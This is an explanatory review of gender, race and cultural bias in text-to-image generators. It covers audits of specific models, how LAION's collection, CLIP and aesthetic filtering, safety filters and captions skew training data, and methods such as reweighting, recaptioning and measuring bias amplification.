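Even sensible filtering can change the result. Girrbach and colleagues dropped images that showed no person or people of different genders, which removed about 29% of roughly 3.2 million images. If a model tends to draw men alone and women in mixed groups, the remaining images will understate how often it draws women. It is safest to report how many images have no label and how much they could change the result. Suppose 100 images show 18 women, 70 men and 12 unclear figures. Women are about 20% of the clear cases, but their share of all 100 could be anywhere from 18% to 30%.

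### What audits of finished systems have found

Early audits covered systems that few people use now. In 2023, Luccioni and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion v1.4, Stable Diffusion v2 and DALL·E 2 with US labour statistics. They ranked professions by their share of women and divided them into fifths. In the middle fifth, women held 47% of the real jobs, but only 32% of Stable Diffusion v1.4's images and 6% of DALL·E 2's fell into clusters associated with the word "woman". In the fifth with the most women, women held 87% of the real jobs, and the image shares were 83% for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 56% for DALL·E 2. Stable Diffusion v1.4 came close to the real share in mostly female jobs but made balanced jobs look mostly male.

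Newer systems do not all skew towards the same gender. In Balestri's audit, 94% of the people in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures were women, while 71% of those in GPT Image 1.5's were men. A labelling program classified about 96% of the people in each set as white. It found 38 Black people in GPT Image 1.5's 1,600 images and none in Gemini's, yet the people in Gemini's images had darker skin on average. Balestri attributes this partly to make-up and warm lighting, which affect measured skin colour. The program may also have labelled some darker-skinned people as white, so the 96% figure may be too high.

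Mucher and colleagues chose prompts for which the US census provides a racial breakdown. Each of their 150 prompts named an occupation, a place such as Baltimore, or a surname, and they generated 100 images per prompt from each of three models. They scored the mismatch between the images' racial shares *P* and the census shares *Q* by total variation distance:

TVD = ½ · Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

The sum runs over the racial categories *x*, and the result is the fraction of images that would have to change category to match the census. The average was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Even a model that generated each group with the same probability as its share of the US population would score about 0.06 on 100 images because of chance.

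The ranking also doesn't show which groups are underrepresented. Imagen 4 Fast produced only 172 images labelled as Black, about 1% of its total, and fell below the Black share in the census on every prompt where that share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the worst score partly because it generated too many Asian people, for example as CEOs, but it also had the darkest and most varied skin tones of the three. Someone who cared mainly about the range of skin tones could reasonably reverse the ranking.

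Comparisons with workforce data don't always show that models exaggerate a skew. Klassert and colleagues found that four of the five models they audited drew a smaller share of men in technical jobs than German employment statistics record. This is weak evidence, because they could only roughly match their 151 occupations to the broad sectors in those statistics.

Skew can also affect how people look when the prompt states their group. In Alvero and colleagues' audit, which included GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8, raters found the faces from all 23 systems with enough ratings more attractive than photographs of real people. Faces from prompts for Nigerians ranked last on all three automatic measures. In a hiring experiment, participants who had seen very attractive generated faces chose to interview 72.5% of a set of real candidates, compared with 77.4% for participants who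 had seen only real faces. The researchers had picked those generated faces for their looks, so ordinary output may have a weaker effect.

*Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the largest audit by number of models, tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. Its bias score measures how closely images match the prompt, not how they represent gender or race. The score combines how often objects appear that the prompt did not request, how far the objects in the picture differ from those in the prompt, and how often a classifier fails to recognise the requested object. An apple shown on a tree counts against a model if the prompt asked only for an apple. Using three images for each of 100 objects, the study concluded that general-purpose models were becoming less biased by this measure, while models tuned for art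 and animation were becoming more so. These trends do not show whether models draw more female doctors than they used to.

### Skew in pictures without people

Prompts for everyday objects tend to produce Western or American designs, according to a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi cited in *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Choi and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt says whom an object is for. They used GPT Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL to generate images of eight kinds of object, including cars, laptops and sofas. For each object, one prompt named only the object and nine others added a group, as in "car for women". With 20 images per prompt from each model, this made 8,000 images. GPT-4o labelled colours, shapes and other features, and its labels matched a human check 92.3% of the time. The labels could be biased because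 GPT-4o and GPT Image-1 come from the same company, but labelling models from Google and Alibaba gave similar results on a subset.

For 852 combinations of model, object, prompt and feature, about 27% of the total, the feature was the same in all 20 images. Every laptop "for women" from FLUX.2 Pro was rose gold. Not all of this uniformity is stereotyping, since GPT Image-1 also drew a sedan every time the prompt was simply for a car. Stereotyping is clearer when adding a group to the prompt changes the images, as when GPT Image-1 switched from sedans to hatchbacks for young adults.

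Choi and colleagues scored such changes from 0 (the same mix of features) to 1 (nothing in common). Adding "middle-aged" or "white" changed the images least (average scores of 0.22 and 0.23), and adding "elderly" changed them most (0.30). They infer that the models' defaults resemble designs for middle-aged and white people. That may be right, but a model that largely ignored the words "for white people" would also produce a low score.

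The scores also contain a lot of noise. To measure it, Choi and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled labels gave a score as high as the real one. Stable Diffusion XL's average scores were around 0.2, yet only 18 of its 72 comparisons were significant at the 1% level, against 70 of 72 for GPT Image-1. Any score that cannot fall below zero needs a baseline like this, especially with only 20 images per prompt. Failures to follow the prompt can also distort results. More than half of Stable Diffusion XL's images included people or several objects despite instructions not to, which made its output look more varied than it was.

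### Finding skews that nobody listed

An audit that counts only men and women will miss skews in other details, such as rose gold laptops. Several methods therefore use language models, or models that answer questions about images, to suggest what to measure. TIBET, which Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues published in 2024, identifies biases that might be relevant to a given prompt and tests for them with counterfactual prompts, which change one detail at a time. For "a doctor", these might be "a female doctor" and "an elderly doctor". If the images for the original prompt look much more like those for one counterfactual than those for another, this suggests a skew.

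OpenBias, from D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues in the same year, also works without a fixed list. Choi and colleagues describe it as finding unrequested features, such as a particular brand, colour or style, that keep appearing in images from neutral prompts.

Choi and colleagues used a simpler form of discovery in their audit. For each model and object, they showed GPT-4o 20 sample images without saying which group each was for, and asked it to name four features that distinguished them. For cars, it suggested body type, headlights, wheels and background lighting. They still found some of the strangest results by looking through all 8,000 images themselves. GPT Image-1 put "Black is Beautiful" on cups for Black people, and both Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro generated menstrual cups for "cup for women". A program that records the colour and handle of every cup could easily miss these results.

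Automatic discovery can only find features that the language model proposes or the vision model can detect, and both may have the same gaps as the generator. It also produces false positives, since about five in a hundred candidate features with no real skew will look significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers can limit these by finding candidates in one set of images and testing them on a fresh set, with a stricter threshold when there are many candidates. They can then measure any feature that passes with the same counting and correction used for the share of women among doctors.

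## Dataset bias: collection, filtering, captions and how to correct them

An audit can show that 14% of the doctors a system generates are women, but not whether the training images had the same skew. Checking that requires examining the images, which outsiders can rarely do. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) note in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that Stability AI named the datasets behind early versions of Stable Diffusion but described the data for a 2024 version only vaguely. Much of the research on dataset bias therefore uses LAION, a family of public datasets from a non-profit organisation of the same name. The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION images, and LAION's makers documented most of the steps that turned web pages into training examples.

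### From web pages to matched pairs

To build *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched Common Crawl's copies of web pages for images with alt text, a description that a website's owner adds for people who cannot see the image. They dropped texts shorter than five characters, image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, and some redundant or potentially malicious images. About 50 billion image-text pairs remained.

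This collection included only images with alt text. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text. Of the images with alt text, 10.9% used uninformative words such as "blank". Website owners also write alt text to attract search engines, so it can be a string of keywords instead of a description.

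To remove pairs whose text didn't fit the image, Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP, the same model that supplied Stable Diffusion's text encoder. CLIP turns the image and the text into two lists of numbers, *v* and *u*, and the filter computes how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (*v* · *u*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*u*‖)

To build LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues kept English image-text pairs with a CLIP similarity score of at least 0.28 and all other pairs with a score of at least 0.26. This filter removed about 90% of the pairs, leaving 5.85 billion. They acknowledge that it also brings CLIP's own biases into the dataset.

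Hong and colleagues measured whose images this kind of filter removes most often. They did not have LAION's discarded pairs, so they used 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a similar web collection from the DataComp benchmark, and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores. In a random sample of 100,000 images, Amazon's face-analysis program found about 11,000 with exactly one face. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more men than women. Afterwards there were 63.9% more, so the share of women fell from about 41% to 38%. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes more of a group that was already under-represented.

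The loss was uneven within each gender. Up to an estimated age of about 20, images of women and girls were more common than those of men and boys and passed the filter more often. Above that age, images of men were more common and passed more often. Results by race were less predictable. Hong and colleagues grouped the faces by how similar their CLIP embeddings were to those of photographs of people who had stated their race. From lowest to highest pass rate, the groups were Asian, white, Latino and Black. Among images grouped as Black, 35% of those of men and 29% of those of women passed.

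The filter also rejected pairs with words such as "gay" or "transgender" in their captions far more often than pairs with other identity words. But 61% of pairs that mentioned a woman passed, compared with 48% of English pairs in general. The filter seems to disadvantage pictures of women overall while favouring captions that contain the word "woman", which could be because "woman" names something CLIP easily recognises in a picture. Hong and colleagues warn that none of these differences proves that CLIP reacts to the group itself, since some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text. In that case, better captions would help more than a fairer matching model.

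### Language and aesthetic subsets

English made up 35.5% of CommonPool's captions, and the pass rates imply a share of about 57% after filtering. Hong and colleagues see the same problem in LAION's multilingual data. LAION probably lost less non-English data, because Schuhmann and colleagues used a multilingual CLIP model for other languages, whereas DataComp applied one trained on English to every language. Their dataset, LAION-5B, has nearly as many pairs in other languages (2.26 billion) as in English (2.32 billion), plus 1.27 billion with no clear language. Most of the loss came when developers chose a subset. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, used only the English part for much of its training, which left out 60% of LAION-5B.

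The English focus shows in the countries that captions mention. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) counted these mentions in an earlier LAION dataset of about 400 million mainly English image-caption pairs. India and the United States each had about 600,000 images that showed a person, although India has roughly four times as many people. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia had few images relative to their populations. These figures probably understate the American share, because people who write captions for American websites have little reason to add "USA".

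Developers often filter the data further by predicted beauty. LAION's aesthetics predictor uses an image's CLIP embedding to estimate how people would rate it from 1 to 10. Taylor and colleagues traced its training ratings to three sources. About 60% of the images were photographs from an English-language competition website, rated by its members. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. The remaining 6% were pictures with logos, rated by 18 volunteers. LAION's founder explained in a video that he chose how to combine the three sources according to his own taste.

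About 1.2 billion English-captioned images score at least 4.5 on this predictor, but only about 625,000 reach 6.5, a threshold researchers often use to select high-quality images. Taylor and colleagues compared the captions above and below 6.5. Of the identity terms they tested, "woman" and "women" increased most in frequency above the threshold, where they appear in 15,706 captions, while words for men became less frequent. Only 102 captions above the threshold contain "gay", nine contain "transgender", and none contains "non-binary". Not all of the words counted refer to people. Taylor and colleagues found "white" in 9,617 captions above the threshold, but when Hong and colleagues inspected CommonPool captions containing "white" or "black", the words usually described clothes.

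The bias in the predictor's scores is easier to see in art collections with reliable labels. Of 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, 177 scored at least 6.5. None of the 6,191 works from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas scored that high, nor did any of the 13,054 in the Islamic department. Sixty Japanese woodblock prints did, so the scores do not simply favor Western work. The predictor also gave low scores to sculpture and abstract art. It rated only one of 762 Picassos above 6.5, compared with 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of realistic Paris street scenes.

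Much of this may reflect a preference for images that look like good photographs. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened or darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces by fixed amounts, changing nothing else. The LAION predictor usually scored the original above both the lighter and darker versions, with only a slight lean towards lighter skin. The same test on AI-generated faces had suggested a strong preference for darker skin, so an audit based only on generated images would have been badly misleading.

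Xu's result is evidence against a strong preference for one skin tone, but the test changed only lightness, not hair or facial features. Even a filter that scores all skin tones equally can reduce a group's share if fewer of that group's pictures come from skilled photographers. The effect was probably milder for Stable Diffusion v1-2 than it would be with a cutoff of 6.5, because its developers set the cutoff at 5. Developers also use similar scorers to tune generators after the main training, which can cause a different kind of skew.

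### A safety filter that removed more women than men

LAION's makers tagged about 3% of images as pornographic or sexualised but let users decide whether to remove them. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 after a researcher found images of child sexual abuse in it, and the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Developers have good reason to filter strictly, but a strict filter can also change who appears in the remaining images.

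OpenAI's 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a case in which filtering made a gender bias worse. OpenAI trained classifiers to catch nearly all violent and sexual images, even if they also removed harmless ones. The classifiers removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images broke no rule. OpenAI then trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data drew more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

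OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves might be biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats both explanations.

These losses look too small to explain the images. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 47.8%. Perhaps the filters removed a much larger share of pictures of women in business settings than of women overall, or training enlarged a small change in the data. OpenAI published no counts for the CEO images, so we can't tell which.

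The repair was to give some of the remaining images more influence. Suppose a dataset has 500 images of women and 500 of men, and a filter drops 20% of the women's images and 5% of the men's. Of the 875 images left, 400 show women, or 45.7%. To restore the balance, the developer divides 1 by the fraction of each group that survived. This gives a weight of 1/0.80 = 1.25 for women's images and 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 for men's. During training, each image's error is multiplied by its weight *w*:

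*w* · ‖*ε* − *ε̂*(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*)‖²

The 400 images of women now have the influence of 500, and so do the 475 images of men. Giving an image a weight of 2 would have about the same effect as putting it in the dataset twice.

OpenAI wanted a method that did not need a list of affected groups. It drew equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and trained another classifier to guess which dataset each came from. The weight was then

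*w* = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In the example, women make up 50% of the unfiltered images and 45.7% of the filtered ones. A classifier that used only gender would give images of women a weight of 50/45.7 ≈ 1.09 and images of men a weight of 50/54.3 ≈ 0.92. These weights are 1.25 and 1.05 scaled by a common factor, so they restore the same balance.

If this classifier learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would give every remaining image the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories without reproducing the filter's decisions on individual images.

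With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. After fine-tuning with them, the filtered generator behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had seen the problem. This met OpenAI's standard of matching the unfiltered data, but the unfiltered generator already generated more male than female CEOs, and OpenAI left that skew for later work.

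Weighting also cannot restore the images the filter removed. Suppose 60 of the 500 women and 60 of the 500 men in the example are swimmers, and the filter mistakes 50 of the female swimmers and 10 of the male swimmers for sexual content. The totals and the weights stay the same.

| Stage | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| After the filter | 400 | 475 | 45.7% |
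| After weighting by gender | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Swimmers only, after weighting | 12.5 | 52.6 | 19% |

The dataset as a whole is balanced again, but a generator trained on it would probably draw mostly male swimmers. OpenAI's classifier used the whole image, so it could in principle detect that female swimmers had become rarer, but ten pictures would still have to represent sixty.

### What captions leave out

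People tend to write down what is unexpected. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) compares descriptions of photographs in Dutch, English and German. People often described non-white people with words such as "black" or "Asian". In Dutch and German, they called someone white only to distinguish that person from someone of another ethnicity in the same picture. Linguists call this markedness. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) explains that the default category needs no label, while other categories get one.

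Captions that mention gender more often for women than for men, a pattern called markedness, change what a model learns from the plain word "doctor". Suppose that 100 images of doctors show 70 men and 30 women, and the captions say "female doctor" for 20 of the women but "male doctor" for only 5 of the men. The images captioned simply "doctor" then show 65 men and 10 women, so women make up 13% of them rather than 30%. The model also learns about doctors in general from the "female doctor" images, so the share of women it generates for a neutral prompt might fall between 13% and 30%. Users can still get images of women by prompting for a "female doctor". Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that this kind of mismatch between captions and prompts can make a model seem to amplify bias much more than it does.

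Markedness also affects studies that count words in captions. Taylor and colleagues found that words for Asian and African people fared better above their aesthetic cut than words for Europeans. They suggest that the predictor may score images of Asian and African people higher, or that captions may not mention when someone is white. Counting the people in the images avoids this problem.

### The people in LAION-400M

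Girrbach and colleagues counted the people in LAION-400M. Some links had stopped working by September 2022, but the team could still download about 376 million images. An object detector drew 277 million boxes around people. The team discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels became unreliable at that size, and kept about 200 million boxes in 108 million images. One person checked the detector's work on 200 images. In 82.5% of them the boxes were correct, in 10% a box surrounded something other than a person, and in 7.5% at least one person had no box.

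To label gender, the team used three image-interpreting models to sort a sample of 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. The team then chose 25,000 boxes per category from those on which all three models agreed, accepting agreement between two for some of the rare mixed cases. A smaller classifier trained on these examples labelled the whole dataset. The team labelled race and ethnicity similarly, using seven groups and an "unclear" label.

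The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on its own test images, but these were probably easier than average because three models had already agreed on most of them. On two other datasets, it agreed with human labels 95% and 90% of the time. On another 648 images, it never confused men with women. Its errors came from assigning a gender to people whose gender the human judges thought unclear, sometimes because of their clothes. For race and ethnicity, agreement between the classifier and people had a kappa of 0.638. Agreement between two people was only slightly higher, at 0.654, so much of the uncertainty lies in the categories themselves.

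Men made up about 42% of the boxes and women 35%, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Of the boxes showing just men or women, about 55% were men, a much smaller skew than many generators show for individual occupations. White people made up about 28% of the boxes, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half the boxes had no clear race or ethnicity, so white people were a majority of those that did.

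Overall shares reveal little about particular words, so Girrbach and colleagues also searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. They compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the dataset as a whole:

| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
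| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people thus appeared with crime words about three times as often as expected from their overall share. The list includes "arrest", "assault" and "prosecution", so some of the people in these pictures may be victims, police officers or lawyers. But a generator trained on these pairs could still learn to connect the words with the faces, whatever the people's roles.

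Captions of Middle Eastern people were also the most often negative in tone, at 40% of those that were not neutral, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women. However, a hate-speech detector flagged captions of women more often than captions of men. Much of what it flagged was sexual content, and its training data included hatred of women, so captions can be pleasant about women on average and still degrade them more often.

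Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe each person and looked for recurring topics in the descriptions. The descriptions linked Middle Eastern men with weapons and the military, and Black men with basketball but also with assault and injury. They linked White women with pregnancy, flowers and beauty pageants. White people's topics tended to be less tied to a region or religion, which Girrbach and colleagues interpret as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. Because a model wrote the descriptions, some of these associations may come from the model rather than the dataset.

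### How well the data predicts the generated images

Girrbach and colleagues then tested how closely gender bias in models follows the pictures that accompany a word. They took the 2,617 words for social roles and traits that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they selected images showing only men or only women and calculated the share with women. They had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 make 100 usable images for each word with a prompt such as "A picture of a sailor", and calculated the same share.

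The two shares had a correlation of 0.80 for both versions. To express how much of the difference between words the data could predict, the team fitted a straight line and calculated

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

Here *y*ᵢ is the share of women in the images generated for word *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the share the line predicts from the dataset, and *ȳ* is the average over all words. The result was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the result ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the face and body images used to test it. The team summarizes these results by saying that the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias.

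The 64% is the share of the variation between words in the gender balance of generated images that can be predicted from the data. It does not mean that the data causes 64% of the skew in pictures of doctors. If a model produced 20 points fewer women for every word, the fitted line would lie 20 points lower, and *R*² would not change. Many words that accompanied mostly women in the data produced mostly men in Stable Diffusion. Because the result is a correlation, some of the 64% may have come through Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which learned from a separate web dataset that probably shares many of LAION's stereotypes.

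Even so, the result is strong evidence that simple counts matter. Fitting curves instead of straight lines improved *R*² by only one to three points, so most of the unexplained variation must come from something other than how often a word is paired directly with men or women. One possible source is indirect links between words. If "surgeon" often appears near "doctor" in captions, a skew in the images of one may affect the other. Results for race were inconclusive because too few words appeared with enough images of non-white people.

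### Rebalancing and targeted collection

If bias depends on how many images show each group, changing those numbers should help. A developer can remove images of over-represented groups, give more weight to images of the others or collect new ones. In a dataset of 10,000 images of doctors, where 8,000 show men and 2,000 show women, deleting 6,000 images of men would make the numbers equal but lose 60% of the dataset. Giving the images of women a weight of 4 would balance the groups without losing any images. Adding 6,000 new images of women would do the same and also add variety.

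The dataset behind CLIP is an early example of rebalancing. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for image-text pairs that matched about 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. The cap stopped common subjects from crowding out rare ones, but it did not balance the people shown within each subject, so the pairs for "doctor" could still show mostly men. Hong and colleagues cite a study in which CLIP labelled men as "doctor" or "executive" more often than women.

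Giving small groups equal influence can require extreme weights. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) report in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* that one set of labelled web images contained 2,231 of white people and 16 of Middle Eastern people. For the two groups to have equal influence, each of the 16 would have to count about 139 times. Weighting images this heavily could lead a model to copy them, as OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2 suggests. When OpenAI generated images for 50,000 training prompts, a few hundred were copies of training images, all of which had many near-duplicates in the dataset. After it removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, it found no more copies. The copied pictures were almost all simple graphics, so photographs of faces may be harder to memorise. But if a generator learned one group from only 16 heavily weighted photographs,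 its pictures of that group could still all look alike. Limiting the weight to 10 would reduce the risk, but the group would then have only 7% of the two groups' combined influence.

New pictures avoid the repetition, but a larger dataset is not necessarily better balanced. Girrbach and colleagues cite an audit in which moving from LAION-400M to LAION's 2-billion-pair dataset doubled the gender skew of CLIP-type models. Choosing images to fill the gaps helps, but there are many gaps. A developer would need about 3.7 million suitable pictures to have 100 for each combination of two genders, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 2,617 words in Girrbach and colleagues' test. That is under 1% of LAION-400M, and many of these pictures already exist, but the missing ones are by definition the hardest to find on the web.

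The source of the new pictures matters too. If most of the added female doctors came from one stock-photo agency, the generator could learn to associate female doctors with bright studios and smiles. Consent is also a problem. Girrbach and colleagues want future collections to let people state their own gender and ethnicity, which web scraping does not allow. Taylor and colleagues warn that including more people can also harm them, since others can use the same data to make deepfakes or replace the artists whose work it contains.

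None of this work involved training a large image generator on a rebalanced version of LAION. OpenAI's repair is the closest to a direct test, but it corrected a recent, moderate change with many images still available. Correcting a skew of 80 to 20, or of 2,231 to 16, is harder.

### Rewriting the captions

Recaptioning replaces alt text with machine-written descriptions, usually so that generated images match prompts more closely. This helps someone who asks for a female doctor, but the effect on a prompt that doesn't specify gender depends on how the new captions describe gender.

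In the earlier example with 30 women among 100 doctors, a captioner that never mentioned gender would put all 100 under "doctor", and the share of women for that word would rise from 13% to 30%. But the generator would have trouble drawing a female doctor on request. If the captioner always mentioned gender, requests that specify gender would work well, but no image would have a plain "doctor" caption, and the response to a neutral prompt would be hard to predict. A developer could use both versions of each caption, choosing between them at random with the same probability for men and women. This would keep the share of women for the plain word at 30%, but would not raise it to 50%, because recaptioning does not change who is in the pictures.

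New captions can also remove harmful associations from the text. Girrbach and colleagues checked model-written descriptions of the people in LAION-400M and found few crime words and a mostly positive tone. If a news photo's alt text includes "terror suspect" and the new caption is "a man in a grey jacket", the generator can no longer learn to link that face with terrorism from the text. Nobody has yet measured how much training on such captions changes a generator's pictures. The new captions also remove some news context that users may want.

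In tests by Chen and colleagues, two older captioning models used a word for the wrong gender in 5% and 11% of their captions. Current models are probably more accurate, but their errors can follow stereotypes, just as labelling errors in an audit can. Before recaptioning a whole dataset, a developer can have people check a few hundred captions for each of the most important combinations of gender and occupation.

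### Generated images in training data

A developer can also fill gaps with generated images, which costs little and avoids photographing anyone. Generated images also enter datasets unintentionally when people post them online and crawlers collect them. In both cases, the new model learns the skew of the older model that made the images.

Whether this becomes a worsening cycle depends on the older model and on how many real images remain. Let *p*₀ be the share of women in real pictures of doctors, *p*ₖ the share in the *k*-th training set, *α* the fraction of generated images, and *f* the change that a generator makes to the share it learned from. Then

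*p*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − *α*) · *p*₀ + *α* · *f*(*p*ₖ)

Suppose 30% of the doctors in real images are women, and each generator draws women two-thirds as often as they appear in its training set. If half of every new dataset is generated, the share of women in the data falls from 30% to 25%, then to 23.3%, and levels off at 22.5%. If a fifth is generated, it levels off at 27.7%. With no real images, it falls towards zero. A generator that draws women more often than they appear in its training set would raise the share, which is why a developer might add generated images on purpose.

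In practice, generated training images can widen some gaps between groups and narrow others. Chen and colleagues took about 2.8 million captioned web images and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of them with pictures that Stable Diffusion v1.5 made from the same captions. They trained a version of CLIP on each mixture and tested how its performance differed between groups. As the generated share rose, the gap between age groups in how well the model found the right image for a caption widened steadily. On the same data, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin hardly changed. Half of their comparisons showed no clear trend.

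They also trained two captioning models the same way on a smaller dataset and measured how much more the wording of the models' captions reveals about a person's skin tone than the original captions do. This measure rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one model and was 2.2 at both the start and the end for the other.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixed results. The real images were already so unbalanced that the generated ones may have added little, and Stable Diffusion v1.5 often blurred faces in groups, which may have kept the new models from learning about gender or age. If the blurring narrowed the gender gap, we should not expect the same benefit from today's generators, which draw faces much better. Chen and colleagues also saw generated pictures that exaggerated cultural stereotypes, for prompts such as a portrait of a tribal dancer.

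*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) describes repeated rounds of this process with image classifiers. The change in bias again depended on the dataset, the model and the generator's quality. Neither study trained a new image generator on the mixture, so neither tests the full cycle in the formula.

The evidence supports keeping plenty of real images in the dataset. Caption quality changed little as Chen and colleagues replaced the first 80% of real images with generated ones, but it dropped sharply when they replaced the last 20%. Developers can also label generated images as they enter the dataset and count the demographic groups in them separately, or remove them, as MOSI.AI did for MOSS-Image. A developer who adds generated images to correct a gender skew also needs to check how they affect the balance of ages and races.

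## Separating what the data explains from what the model adds

Girrbach and colleagues could predict 60–70% of the variation in gender bias across words from counts in LAION-400M, but this doesn't show whether the generated images were more skewed than the training images. Several studies have found generated images that were more skewed, although in theory they should not be, because training pushes a network to match its data.

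Seshadri and colleagues call this the bias amplification paradox, and they traced most of it to how researchers choose the training images for the comparison. What a developer should fix depends on whether the generator only repeats the skew in its data or increases it. Better images or captions should be enough in the first case, but in the second, part of the skew may remain even after the dataset is corrected.

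### A measure of amplification

Let *G* be the percentage of women in the generated images for an occupation and *T* the percentage in the training images. Amplification is then

*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Each term is a distance from an even split, so *A* is positive when the generated images are further from even than the training images and negative when they are closer.

Suppose women make up 10% of a model's engineers and 25% of the engineers in its training images. Then *A* = 40 − 25 = 15 points, which looks like strong amplification. But the 25% averages two kinds of caption. According to Seshadri and colleagues, women are 40% of the engineers in images whose captions mention gender, and only 10% where the captions do not. The prompt "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender either. Measured against only the captions that don't mention gender, *A* = 40 − 40 =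 0, so the model has reproduced the share of women found in its data for the plain word "engineer".

The difference comes from markedness, the tendency of captions to mention gender more often when it is unusual for the occupation. In the LAION images that Seshadri and colleagues sampled, captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male mechanics.

### How much of the gap comes from the captions

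Seshadri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 on 62 occupations. For each occupation, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, which asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling, and a photo of the person at work. For comparison, they took 500 random LAION images whose captions contained the occupation's name. They kept images with a single face and used CLIP to label gender, dropping images where CLIP was less than 90% confident. Seven people also labelled 200 of the images, and CLIP agreed with the majority 98% of the time.

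With these random captions, average amplification was 12.57 points for version 1.4. The team then changed the training images used for comparison but kept the same generated images. One change dropped captions with gendered words, pronouns or recognisable first names, which removed about 60% of them. Another replaced the random captions with the 500 most similar to each prompt, as judged by a language model unrelated to Stable Diffusion. This also made the subjects of the training images more like those of the generated images. Random captions with the word "president" included heads of companies and a basketball executive, while the presidents in the similar captions and the generated images were mostly heads of state.

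| Training images used for comparison | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Finally, they used the original random captions as prompts, generating ten images from each, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure is low partly because more than half of the captions stated a gender, and the model drew the stated gender 98% of the time, which leaves little room for amplification. For captions that did not mention gender, the average was 2.05 points. Paraphrased captions gave almost the same results (0.69 overall and 2.49 without gender), so the low amplification was not just due to the model memorising captions.

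For someone who types a short neutral prompt, 4.35 points is the more relevant estimate. Even by that estimate, roughly two-thirds of the apparent amplification came from comparing the wrong images. Someone who types "engineer" gets few images of women whatever the cause, but the finding does suggest the remedy that Seshadri and colleagues propose, which is to rewrite training captions to resemble the prompts people use.

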